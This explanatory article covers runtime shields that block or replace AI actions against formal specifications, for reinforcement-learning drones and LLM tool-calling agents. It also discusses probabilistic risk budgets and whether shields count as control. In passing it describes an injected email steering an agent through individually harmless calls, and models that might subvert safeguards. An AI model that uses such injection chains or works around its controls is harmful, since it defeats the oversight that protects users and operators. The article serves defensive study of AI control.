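# Runtime shields for AI actions: what formal specifications can and cannot guarantee

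## What a runtime shield is

A runtime shield is a component that stands between an AI system and whatever the system acts on. It checks each proposed action against a formal specification, which states allowed and forbidden behaviour in a language with exact meaning, and blocks or replaces any action that would break the specification. Shielding is a form of runtime enforcement, which means making a system obey a specification while it runs by stopping violations before they take effect. Computer scientists first built shields for electronic circuits, then for agents that learn by trial and error, and since 2025 they have built similar checks for language models that operate other software.

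*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone crosses a map of square cells, some with buildings, and a southwest wind can blow it off course. When the software flying the drone picks a turn that could send it into a wall, the shield replaces the turn with a safe move.

A language model working as a customer-service agent could refund the wrong person if it acts before confirming who the customer is. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an online shop whose rules require the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, "before proceeding with any task". A shield that enforces this rule refuses any refund call made before that check. In the case the paper traces in detail, a customer asks to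 return a digital camera and the model tries to look up the order immediately. The paper's system, AGENT-C, finds no identification earlier in the session, rejects the lookup and steers the model towards identifying the customer first.

### Where the shield sits

The drone and the shop agent follow the same loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the action changes the environment, and the environment returns a new observation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent trains by trial and error, the environment also returns a numerical reward, and over many rounds the agent learns a policy, which maps situations to actions. For a language-model agent, the actions that matter are tool calls, which are requests to run a software function, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The observation is what the function returns.

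The shield sits between the agent and its environment. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, points out that a language model cannot act on the outside world directly; another program has to read its output and run the tools. The model therefore cannot bypass a check placed between it and its tools, as long as all tool traffic passes through that check.

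A runtime shield does not check what an agent says in conversation. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that *MENTOR*, their shield for agents that follow company manuals, acts only on tool calls and cannot ensure that what the agent writes in plain language is correct. For example, an agent whose shield blocks wrongful refunds can still promise one to a customer.

### What the shield checks against

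A company usually starts with written rules in ordinary language. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a model may interpret such rules in different ways, that nobody can verify them as written, and that a formal guarantee needs a symbolic specification. For instance, the shop's rule is that refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. As a specification, this becomes a condition on the refund call that a program can evaluate: the payment method in the call either matches the one on record for that order or is a gift card.

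Many specifications also concern time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The paper expresses these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. F means "eventually" and G means "always", so G(level < 100) requires the level to be below 100 at every step.

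To determine when to step in, a shield needs both the specification and an environment model, which is a formal description of how the world responds to actions. In the tank's model, an open valve lets in between one and two litres per second, and between zero and one litre per second flows out. A tank holding 94 litres still meets the specification, but an opened valve stays open for three seconds, which could add six litres if nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

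A monitor that watched only the water level would detect no violation until it was too late. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that classical enforcement changes a system's behaviour only once the record of events would start to violate the specification, and that with a learning agent this may be too late to guarantee safety.

The model can be coarse. A drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, since neither matters for collisions. But the model must be right about what it includes, because a shield does not protect against a danger that its model marks as harmless.

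Tool-call shields differ in how much they consider beyond the current request. AWS's product applies its rules to each request separately, using only the data that come with that request. AGENT-C also checks the history of earlier calls. MENTOR also models the results that each tool might return, so it can block a call that would make a later violation unavoidable. The difference matters because, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an attacker can plant an instruction in an email that leads an agent through a series of calls that are each ordinary but harmful together. The paper finds that the defences shipped with such agents are mostly rules about single calls or prompts.

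Specifications express two kinds of requirements, and shields handle one much better than the other. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every sequence of events that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is one too, because if the drone hasn't arrived by then, nothing it does later can meet the deadline.

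Without a deadline, "the drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite flight is enough to prove a violation, since the drone might still arrive. A shield therefore has no obvious moment to intervene, and forcing the drone towards the target may only pre-empt what it was about to do anyway. The shield can at least forbid moves that make arrival impossible, such as using up the battery halfway to the target.

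A shield can handle a requirement that something eventually happens if the agent's task has a definite end. In MENTOR's example of booking a business trip, the requested booking must eventually succeed, and the agent ends the task with a special "done" call. MENTOR blocks that call while the booking is outstanding, up to a preset limit on the number of calls.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is forbidden. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both designs for reinforcement learning and called them "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shielding" for one that engineers add at deployment.

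A pre-shield needs an agent that can choose from a restricted set of actions. Several common learning algorithms have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Adding a pre-shield to an algorithm without a masked version can be hard.

A post-shield can be added to an agent whose training is over, and the agent "does not even need to know that it is shielded". Using one during training complicates the reward. If the agent proposes north and the shield sends the drone west instead, the trainer has to decide which action to credit. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The trainer can penalize north, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. Or the trainer can credit north with the reward that west earned, in which case the agent may keep proposing north forever, since the shield always replaces it with a safe action. Either way, the shield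 has to stay on after training because the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

Both designs reappear, slightly changed, in shields for language models. When an agent requests a list of tools from AWS's gateway, the gateway leaves out those the rules would always deny, much as a pre-shield would. It then checks every call the agent makes. It blocks a forbidden call but doesn't replace it, so the model has to process the refusal and try something else.

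Some models are bad at this. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the shield's decision. Their "prompt shield" returns a message with the broken rule and a suggested next call. Their "token shield" intervenes while the model is writing the call, and gives zero probability to any word fragment that could lead only to a forbidden tool. They counted a task as a success only if all five attempts succeeded. On one benchmark, the messages sometimes did little to help Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, while the token shield raised its success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the domain. On the banking tasks of another benchmark, the same model's success rate was 0% without a shield, 76% with messages and 43% with the token shield. The token shield also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which, as Kamath and colleagues note, commercial providers do not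 expose in full.

### Where the idea came from

Control engineers worked out the basic scheme in the 1980s. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham described a process as a generator of strings of events and looked for the largest set of permitted strings that a supervisor could enforce. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) divides events into those the supervisor can disable and those it cannot, such as a machine breakdown or a lost data packet.

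In the survey's best-known example, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one, and it must keep the animals apart, leave both able to get home, and otherwise let them roam as freely as possible. The solution is to shut the mouse in whenever the cat leaves its own room, and to shut the cat in whenever the mouse leaves its own. Designers still want a shield to plan around events that nobody can prevent and to restrict no more than necessary.

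Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), for circuits that are too complex to verify or whose supplier keeps the design secret. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or delay its actions until they were known to be safe. A circuit has to produce an output at every step, so the shield must correct a bad output immediately. Their example is a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads, must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must pass through all-red before the green changes sides. A shield that kept every light red would satisfy all three rules but be useless. *Shield Synthesis* therefore requires minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield may change the output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

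Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. For language-model agents, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, presented what they describe as the first framework for enforcing customizable safety constraints at runtime. An AGENTSPEC rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. If a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the transfer is the trigger; if Bob is not a verified family member, the agent has to ask the user before it pays. AGENT-C followed in December 2025 with rules about the order of calls. AWS released its product for general use on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). MENTOR, from October 2026, restores the look-ahead that reinforcement-learning shields had from the start.

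### Why a second language model is not a shield

Many developers instead guard their agents with a second language model, which reads the proposed action and the rules and gives a verdict. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call these models neural guardrails and contrast them with symbolic ones, which decide by logical deduction. A symbolic guardrail always gives the same answer to the same call, and an engineer can prove properties of it. A neural guardrail's verdict is a statistical prediction, and tests can show that it is rarely wrong but can't rule out errors.

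In the camera return, the agent guarded by DynaGuard, a judge model, looked up the order without identifying the customer and then disclosed the details. Across Kamath and colleagues' benchmarks, agents built on open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time with no guard, 74% with DynaGuard and 100% with AGENT-C. Stronger models narrow the gap. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in a customer-service benchmark, the share of runs that broke a requirement fell from 52% to 20%, which is still far too high for a bank.

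Unlike a logical formula, a judge can interpret a free-text reply from a tool, so recent systems combine the two. In MENTOR, a language model writes the specification beforehand, and another turns the task description and free-text results into fixed labels while the agent runs. Only the decision to allow or block is purely formal. AWS also lets a language model draft rules from plain English, then uses automated reasoning to catch drafts that allow everything or contain impossible conditions. Hong and colleagues hold that a guardrail remains probabilistic if a model generates its rules or helps to execute them. That seems too strict for a rule that a person has read and approved before it takes effect, since from then on it works like any other. But the proof in such a system doesn't show that the specification matches the written rule, or that a model labeled a piece of text correctly.

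### Where opinion divides

If its environment model is correct, a shield blocks what its specification forbids. People disagree about what that achieves. Many who work on formal methods consider it a proof of safety under stated assumptions. Others consider it control of the AI system in the strict sense, or argue that humans now exercise control earlier, when they write the rules. Sceptics answer that no specification can cover an open-ended system. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives them some support by pointing out that a shield requires an environment model and a specification, and that a language-model agent typically has neither. However, Hong and colleagues judged that symbolic methods could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks, though all three concern agents with a narrow job.

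Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is whether anybody can get the specification right. The shop's written rule allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but the condition that Kamath and colleagues give for it tests whether the payment method is a gift card, not whether the card already exists. The second is whether an agent that never takes a forbidden step will complete its task safely, get stuck, or do harm in a way that no rule covers. The third is who is responsible if the specification is wrong and the shield enforces it perfectly: the company that wrote the rule, the engineer or model that translated it, or the vendor whose gateway let the call through.

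## The case that a shield can prove safety

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave safely during or after training. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them are dangerous. Penalizing the dangerous ones doesn't ensure that the agent will avoid them later.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen and two co-authors, argues for combining neural networks with formal methods. Neural networks can learn good behaviour in settings that nobody understands well enough to program by hand, but without guarantees. Formal methods provide guarantees but perform worse and struggle with large problems. With shielding, a network chooses a drone's route, while a program derived from a small formal model of the environment removes the choices that could end in a crash. The safety proof covers only the model and that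 program, so it holds only to the extent that the model is right.

### Working backwards from the crash

The simplest shield in the survey models the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks a direction for the drone, say north, and the environment then chooses whether the drone goes north or the wind pushes it north-east. The game has no probabilities, so a gust that comes once a year counts as much as one that comes every minute. An action is safe only if the agent can still avoid a crash afterwards, whatever the environment does.

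To find the safe actions, an algorithm starts from the crashes and works backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state. For the drone, these are the cells with buildings.
2. Find every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads to a marked state. Mark these as dangerous.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. Mathematicians call this point a fixpoint.
4. The unmarked states form the winning region. In each of them, permit exactly those actions whose every possible outcome stays in the region.

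If D₀ is the set of unsafe states, each round computes

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, some reply of the environment leads from s into Dᵢ}.

The map in the survey has columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, with buildings at 5A and 5B. Suppose the drone is at 4A, just west of a building. If it flies east, it ends up at 5A or 5B and crashes either way. If it flies north, it reaches 4B, unless the wind pushes it into 5B. Both moves can end in a building, so the first round marks 4A as dangerous. One cell further west, at 3A, the wind can push the drone into 4B whichever move it makes. If 4B turns out to be dangerous, then so is 3A, even though neither move from 3A can cause an immediate crash.

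The search has to end because the map has finitely many cells, and it takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

To enforce rules about time, the construction must add timing information to each state. In the water-tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, each state records how recently the valve moved, and switching it again too soon counts as another unsafe state. The combined game has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them. Solving the game gives the 93-litre limit on opening the valve and also a lower limit that is not in the specification. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve stays closed for three seconds, up to three litres can drain in that time, and the tank must not run dry.

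### Why the proof works for any agent

The theorem is that a shielded agent never reaches an unsafe state if it starts in the winning region and the environment does only what the model allows.

Every state in the winning region has at least one action whose every outcome stays in the region, because otherwise the backward search would have marked that state. The shield therefore always has an action to permit. Since it permits only actions of this kind, the next state is also in the region, whatever the environment does. The same argument applies at every later step. The region contains no unsafe states, so an agent that starts in it never reaches one.

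This argument doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the theorem holds even if the agent has just begun training, has learned something badly wrong, or picks actions at random. No number of test flights could prove as much, since a drone that has survived a million flights might still crash on the next. The argument would also cover a language model's tool calls, given a correct model of what each tool can return.

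A second theorem shows that the shield blocks only actions that every correct shield must block. If the shield blocks an action, the environment has some reply that takes the agent out of the winning region, to a state from which the environment can force a crash. A shield that permitted the action could not prevent that crash. Alshiekh and colleagues proved both theorems for their construction. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, adds that there is only one least-interfering pre-shield, and that it never restricts an agent that would have obeyed the specification anyway.

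Here, an agent that risks harm does not count as obedient, even if no harm occurs. Under an earlier definition, a shield was not supposed to interfere with any run that never visits an unsafe state. Cano Córdoba gives a small game in which such a run passes through a state where the environment could have caused harm but did not. A shield that guarantees safety has to prevent that run too.

The proof also assumes that the shield knows the current state. If the sensors report late, the shield must account for everything that might have happened since the last report. Cano Córdoba proves a matching theorem for delayed observations, but the game it relies on can have exponentially more states. If the sensors show only part of the state, finding the best behaviour can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Engineers can still build a cautious shield in that situation, but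 it permits only some of the safe actions.

### Shields that accept some risk

Absolute safety often can't be achieved. A delivery drone can't always avoid another aircraft that flies erratically, and its sensors will occasionally fail. A model that ignores sensor failures is too optimistic, but a worst-case model in which the sensors may always fail leaves the agent unable to do anything useful.

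A probabilistic shield instead uses a model that assigns a probability to each outcome, and it blocks an action only if the risk is too high. Over unlimited time, even a tiny recurring risk becomes a near certainty, so the shield usually calculates risk over only the next h steps, where h might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can. For an unsafe state, x is always 1. For any other state, x(s, 0) = 0, and

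x(s, h) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the risk of one action, and the minimum picks the least risky action. The shield permits an action if its sum is at most a threshold ε. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one permitted action.

In the drone example, suppose a move goes as intended with probability 0.95 and the wind diverts it north-east with probability 0.05. To simplify the calculation, assume that cells 3B and 4B carry no further risk and that the drone can only go north or east.

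| Move | Risk | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East from 4A | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1 | blocked | blocked |
| North from 4A | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | blocked | permitted |
| East from 3A | 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.0475 | blocked | permitted |
| North from 3A | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0 | permitted | permitted |

With the stricter threshold, 4A has no permitted move and drops out of the winning region, as it did in the game against the wind, so the shield keeps the drone from flying there. With the looser threshold, the drone may enter 4A and leave it by flying north.

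The figure for flying east from 3A is 0.0475 only if the agent then goes north from 4A. That condition is harmless here because the shield would block the alternative. But the formula always assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, and the shield doesn't force it to be.

### How small risks add up

The survey illustrates the consequence of this assumption with an agent that passes through four states in a row. In each, it can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which ends in disaster with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of at most 0.1 over the four steps, so the agent may take B once.

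Suppose the agent is in the second state and is about to use B. The shield could permit it, since the agent can still stick to A afterwards. It could permit B only if the agent hasn't used it before. Or it could never permit B. The survey adopts the first rule. It argues that keeping count of past risks tends to make shields conservative and hard to compute, and penalizes an agent for dangers it has already survived. A ban on B would work in this example, but in general such bans lead to situations where the shield blocks every action.

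They concede that, under their choice, the same reasoning permits B in all four states. An agent that uses B every time meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, which exceeds the 10% limit.

A shield with a 5% threshold ensures that, after each permitted action, the agent *could* still keep the risk of a crash over the next h steps to 5%. This does not prove that at most one flight in twenty will crash. An agent that took a new 5% risk at each of 20 steps would crash in 64% of flights.

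Heck, Macák and colleagues try to fix this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual kind of environment model with probabilities.) Sebastian Junges co-wrote both this paper and the survey. An example in the 2026 paper shows why a shield needs memory. An agent faces two optional risks of 10% each, followed by a third that it can't avoid. If it takes one of the optional risks, the total risk is 19%. If it takes both, the total is 27.1%. Under a limit of 20%, the shield should permit the second optional risk only if the agent didn't take the first.

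Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. An absolute shield is both safe and as permissive as possible, and Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no absolute shield.

Their proof needs only five states. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, and each side offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The specification allows a 50% chance of death. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, dies half the time and stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides always dies.

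Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent chooses the fatal action. The shield has no information about what this agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may restrict an agent that was within the limit. If it permits the action, it must always block the fatal action on the right, which restricts the agent that chooses it only there. A limit on probability applies across all possible runs, but the shield observes only one of them.

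Any shield must therefore make an assumption about the runs it doesn't see. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, and once this exceeds the budget, it permits only the safest actions. It never restricts an agent that is within the limit, but it can't guarantee that the agent stays within it. In the coin-toss example, it would permit the fatal action whichever way the coin lands.

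A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unseen runs and permits a risk only after the agent has been careful enough to offset it. This does guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. Suppose the agent in the example with three risks takes the first one with a probability of one half. That adds 4.5 percentage points to the lowest possible risk, well within the optimistic shield's budget of 10. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case of 27.1% and requires a reduction of 7.1 points. The random choice provides a reduction of only about 4, so the shield blocks it. In the paper's experiments, pessimistic shields permitted no more than absolute ones.

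The paper's better solution is a shield that permits the fatal action on the left and never on the right. This shield is safe, and it could permit nothing more without exceeding the risk limit, so the authors call it "saturated". To approximate this in practice, their algorithm starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has tried to make. For each choice, it calculates the highest total risk any agent could run if the shield also permitted that choice, and adds the choice if the total stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because permitting a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one later.

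An online version needs no log. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next run on. If it updated immediately, it would permit the fatal action on the left when the coin fell left, and the one on the right when it fell right.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated tasks, two of them drone deliveries. The results below are for the smaller drone map, with a limit of 20% and an agent trained to deliver packages without regard to safety.

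| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each step separately | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |

On a battery-management task with a 1% limit on the risk of failure, the older kind of shield, which judges each step separately, did nothing and let through an agent with a 47.9% risk. The new online shield held the same agent to 1.0% and still permitted 79% of its choices. The older kind sometimes did better. On the larger drone map, under a 20% limit, it happened to keep the risk to 13.9% while permitting 91.5% of the agent's choices, against 73.3% for the online shield. But nobody could have known in advance that it would stay under the limit without calculating the risk for that particular agent, a step that a shield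 is supposed to make unnecessary.

The repair is practical at this scale. The online shield handled at least 700 checks per second, even on a model with 87,000 states, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of memory. After about 40,000 construction steps, the log-based shield was in most cases nearly as permissive as it would get.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds information to the model's states and then restricts the agent's actions, which gives a strict safety guarantee in both training and testing. Like the method of Heck and colleagues, it requires the true probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only ranges of probabilities, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent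 explores.

Absolute shields have the strongest claim to proving safety. For probabilistic shields, the claim depends on the kind of shield, and the kind in the survey does not prove that the total risk stays under the threshold.

### Two experiments with drones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two demonstrations, both in simulated grid worlds and both with pre-shields.

In the first experiment, the agent flies a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone. The researchers computed an absolute shield assuming that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. They then trained agents with and without the shield, using the same standard learning algorithm. Each agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

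The shielded agent never had a collision, in training or later. It also reached its best performance in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward, but only after many crashes.

The second experiment has no other drone, but each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. The experiment compares an unshielded agent with agents under three shields, which look 20 steps ahead and use thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

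The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them and earned a lower reward. Stricter thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. Surprisingly, the agents that could take *some* risk learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one that could take none. The paper attributes this flexibility to the shield ruling out only the riskiest routes.

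These are small demonstrations by people who build shields. They illustrate the theorem for absolute shields well enough, but its proof doesn't depend on them. More usefully, they show that safety didn't have to reduce performance. The second experiment doesn't settle the problem of accumulating risk, because the published results give the number of crashes in training but not whether each agent's risk per flight stayed below its threshold.

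### What the guarantee costs

The survey describes several drawbacks, starting with computing effort. Computing time is proportional to the size of the graph, which grows quickly as drones are added. On a map of 36 cells, one drone has 36 possible positions, two drones have 1,296 combinations and three have 46,656. Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, according to the survey, but real applications may need far more.

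In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) describe a shield that took about six hours to compute on an ordinary notebook computer, although it looked only ten steps ahead. They propose analysing only the situations that could come up next, while the agent is still carrying out its last decision. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake collects apples of its own colour and must not run into the other. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially as the shield looked further ahead.

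Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time, so their method suits only agents that can wait. For example, a robot in a corridor can stop at the next junction until the computation finishes. If the shield checks only a few steps ahead, the agent may get into a position where every available action is risky.

Shields can also slow learning. An agent that never sees an unsafe state may learn its task less well, and a strict shield may keep it away from the best solution. In the Snake experiments, a strict shield kept the snake from eating apples when there was even a small chance of a collision, which gave the other snake time to finish its own apples and win. A looser shield gave slightly better results.

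Sometimes no action is safe. If the environment can force a crash from the start, no absolute shield exists, and the only option is to settle for a weaker guarantee. An agent can also end up outside the winning region while it is running, for example because something happened that the model didn't include. The survey recommends a fallback for this case, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. A fallback may well avert the crash, but it can't come with an absolute guarantee, because the environment can force harm from any state outside the winning region.

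### Making something good happen

Everything so far concerns safety properties. Liveness properties are harder to enforce, and the difficulty goes deeper than computing time.

Cano Córdoba demonstrates this with a very simple requirement. An agent chooses between *a* and *b* at every step, forever, and must choose *a* at least once. If the agent always chooses *b*, a correct shield has to overrule it at some point, say at step 100. But another agent might choose *b* for the first 100 steps and *a* from then on. It would have met the requirement without the shield's interference. A shield that waits until step 200 has the same problem with an agent that switches to *a* after step 200. However long the shield waits, it could have waited longer, so no least-interfering shield exists, and the second theorem about absolute shields fails here.

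One solution is to assume that the agent eventually tries every permitted action, as many learning agents do because they sometimes act at random. The shield then only has to keep the goal reachable, as with the drone's battery.

Anand and colleagues avoid that assumption in *Follow the STARs*. Their shield works on agents that choose at random among weighted options, and it shifts the weights gradually. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charging station. A counter goes up by one each time the robot could head for the charger but doesn't. The shield multiplies the counter by a number γ, adds the result to the weight of heading for the charger, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. If this move initially has a 1% chance and γ is 0.1, ten missed opportunities raise the chance to about 50%. The counter returns to zero once the robot heads for the charger. A cut-off removes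 options whose weight has become very small, which ensures that the robot can't put off charging indefinitely.

Anand and colleagues prove that a robot with this shield meets its specification if it starts in a state from which that is possible. They also prove that a small enough γ keeps the interference over any fixed number of steps as low as the engineer likes. However, a low γ may also leave the robot waiting a long time before it charges. An operator can change γ during operation, for instance by raising it when the battery is low, so that the robot charges sooner but with more disruption to its other work. The proof guarantees that the robot will reach the charger eventually, which is all that a liveness property requires. A company with a real robot would probably also want a deadline, which an ordinary shield can enforce.

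### What happens without the shield

Every guarantee in this field applies to the agent and the shield together. Könighofer and colleagues used Snake to test whether an agent trained under a shield picks up safe habits and can later do without it, and they found close to the opposite.

Researchers trained two agents to play a two-player game of Snake, one without a shield and one with a strict shield. They rewarded both for cutting off the other snake, which requires getting dangerously close to it. Each agent then played 1,000 games with no shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870 games, while the agent trained with one won 698 because it had never crashed in training and so had never learned the consequences of crashing.

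The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for every move that the shield blocked, which helped, but not enough. After training with a strict shield, the agent won 776 games without protection, and after training with a loose one, it won 741. The researchers suspect that the agent has trouble learning from these penalties because the shield often blocks a move several steps before the crash it might lead to.

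With a strict shield in place during play, the agents performed almost equally well. Each won between 906 and 925 games, including the one trained without a shield, and none lost through a collision. An operator can therefore add a shield to a finished agent and get the full benefit. Removing the shield from an agent that trained with one removes the guarantee, and may leave the agent more dangerous than if it had never had a shield.

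## The case that blocking actions is control in the strict sense

The shield kept the Snake agents within limits without making them more careful, which people would ordinarily call control. People use "control" loosely, often interchangeably with "oversight", but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*.

In their usage, control prevents failures before or during a system's operation and is part of how people operate the system. Oversight works after the event, or through management and policy, by detecting failures, repairing damage or giving people a reason to avoid the next failure. A shield that refuses a refund to an unidentified customer is control. A manager who reviews last week's refunds exercises oversight, and so does a court that makes the shop pay for a mistake.

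Some oversight, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, happens before any harm. Manheim and Homewood point out that such oversight prevents harm only if somebody responds with a control. They therefore class red-teaming as oversight, although it is also a method in the research field called "AI control", which studies how to keep a model safe even if it tries to subvert its safeguards.

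### Initiate, constrain, circumscribe, terminate

Manheim and Homewood start from a definition from the study of company boards, where the economist Edward Herman in 1981 defined control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A shield does some of these better than others.

Stopping the program is the oldest form of runtime enforcement. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), the computer scientist Fred Schneider described monitors that stop a program to prevent a violation. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) notes that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. Stopping a program can prevent harm but can't make the program do anything useful. A tool-call shield is less drastic because it stops one call and lets the session continue.

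Constraining an action means permitting it only on certain conditions. For example, the shop's agent may issue a refund, but only to the original payment method or a gift card. Circumscribing means limiting which actions the agent has. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, similarly distinguishes authorization, which usually governs what someone may do with a tool, from a gateway, which also governs which tools are available. A pre-shield that gives the drone a list of permitted moves also circumscribes its choices.

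It is harder to show that shields initiate actions. Later monitors could insert actions as well as suppress them, and a post-shield that sends the drone west when the agent chose north starts an action the agent didn't propose. But AWS's gateway only refuses actions, so it never initiates one.

A refusal is usually harmless for a shop, but it may not be for a car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle at high speed. They borrow a remedy from control engineering called a safety filter, which combines a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for switching between them. They train the monitor and the fallback by reinforcement learning, so their filter lacks the proof that a shield has, but unlike a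 gateway that only blocks, it can substitute another action.

Herman's definition joins its four verbs with "or", so a shield that only blocks actions still qualifies as control. It doesn't need to initiate in the way a company board does. Even a shield that replaces actions doesn't do that, since it never decides that the drone should deliver a package. Runtime blocking is a good candidate for the archetypal control mechanism, at least where control means stopping things, because it acts on the action itself, before any harm, and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Manheim and Homewood's examples of technical control include programmed constraints, rule-based limits and formal verification, and a shield combines all three.

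### What control requires

Control needs limits, which either somebody defines in advance or a human sets by judging in real time what to allow. Manheim and Homewood take two further conditions from control theory: the designers must know how the system behaves, and the controller must receive enough feedback about its state.

A shield gets its limits from the specification, its knowledge of the system from the environment model, and its feedback from observations. The safety proof depends on the same three things. Calling a shield "control" is a weaker claim than calling it a proof, because a control can fail and still be a control. Manheim and Homewood say that a user who disables a model's safeguards by retraining it has circumvented a control, which implies that the control existed. By the same reasoning, a shield with a faulty environment model is still a control, though a bad one.

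Their clearest case is a car's fuel-injection system. It works too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers formally describe the system and every relevant scenario, define strict limits and program them in. All the conditions hold because the job is narrow and the engineers understand the machinery.

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, are a more mixed case. Manheim and Homewood group them with aircraft autopilots and caged industrial robots, which combine strict limits with continuous human monitoring. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains that a "smart" pump checks the programmed rate against preset limits for the drug and the part of the hospital. Clinicians can override a soft limit by confirming the rate, but can't override a hard one.

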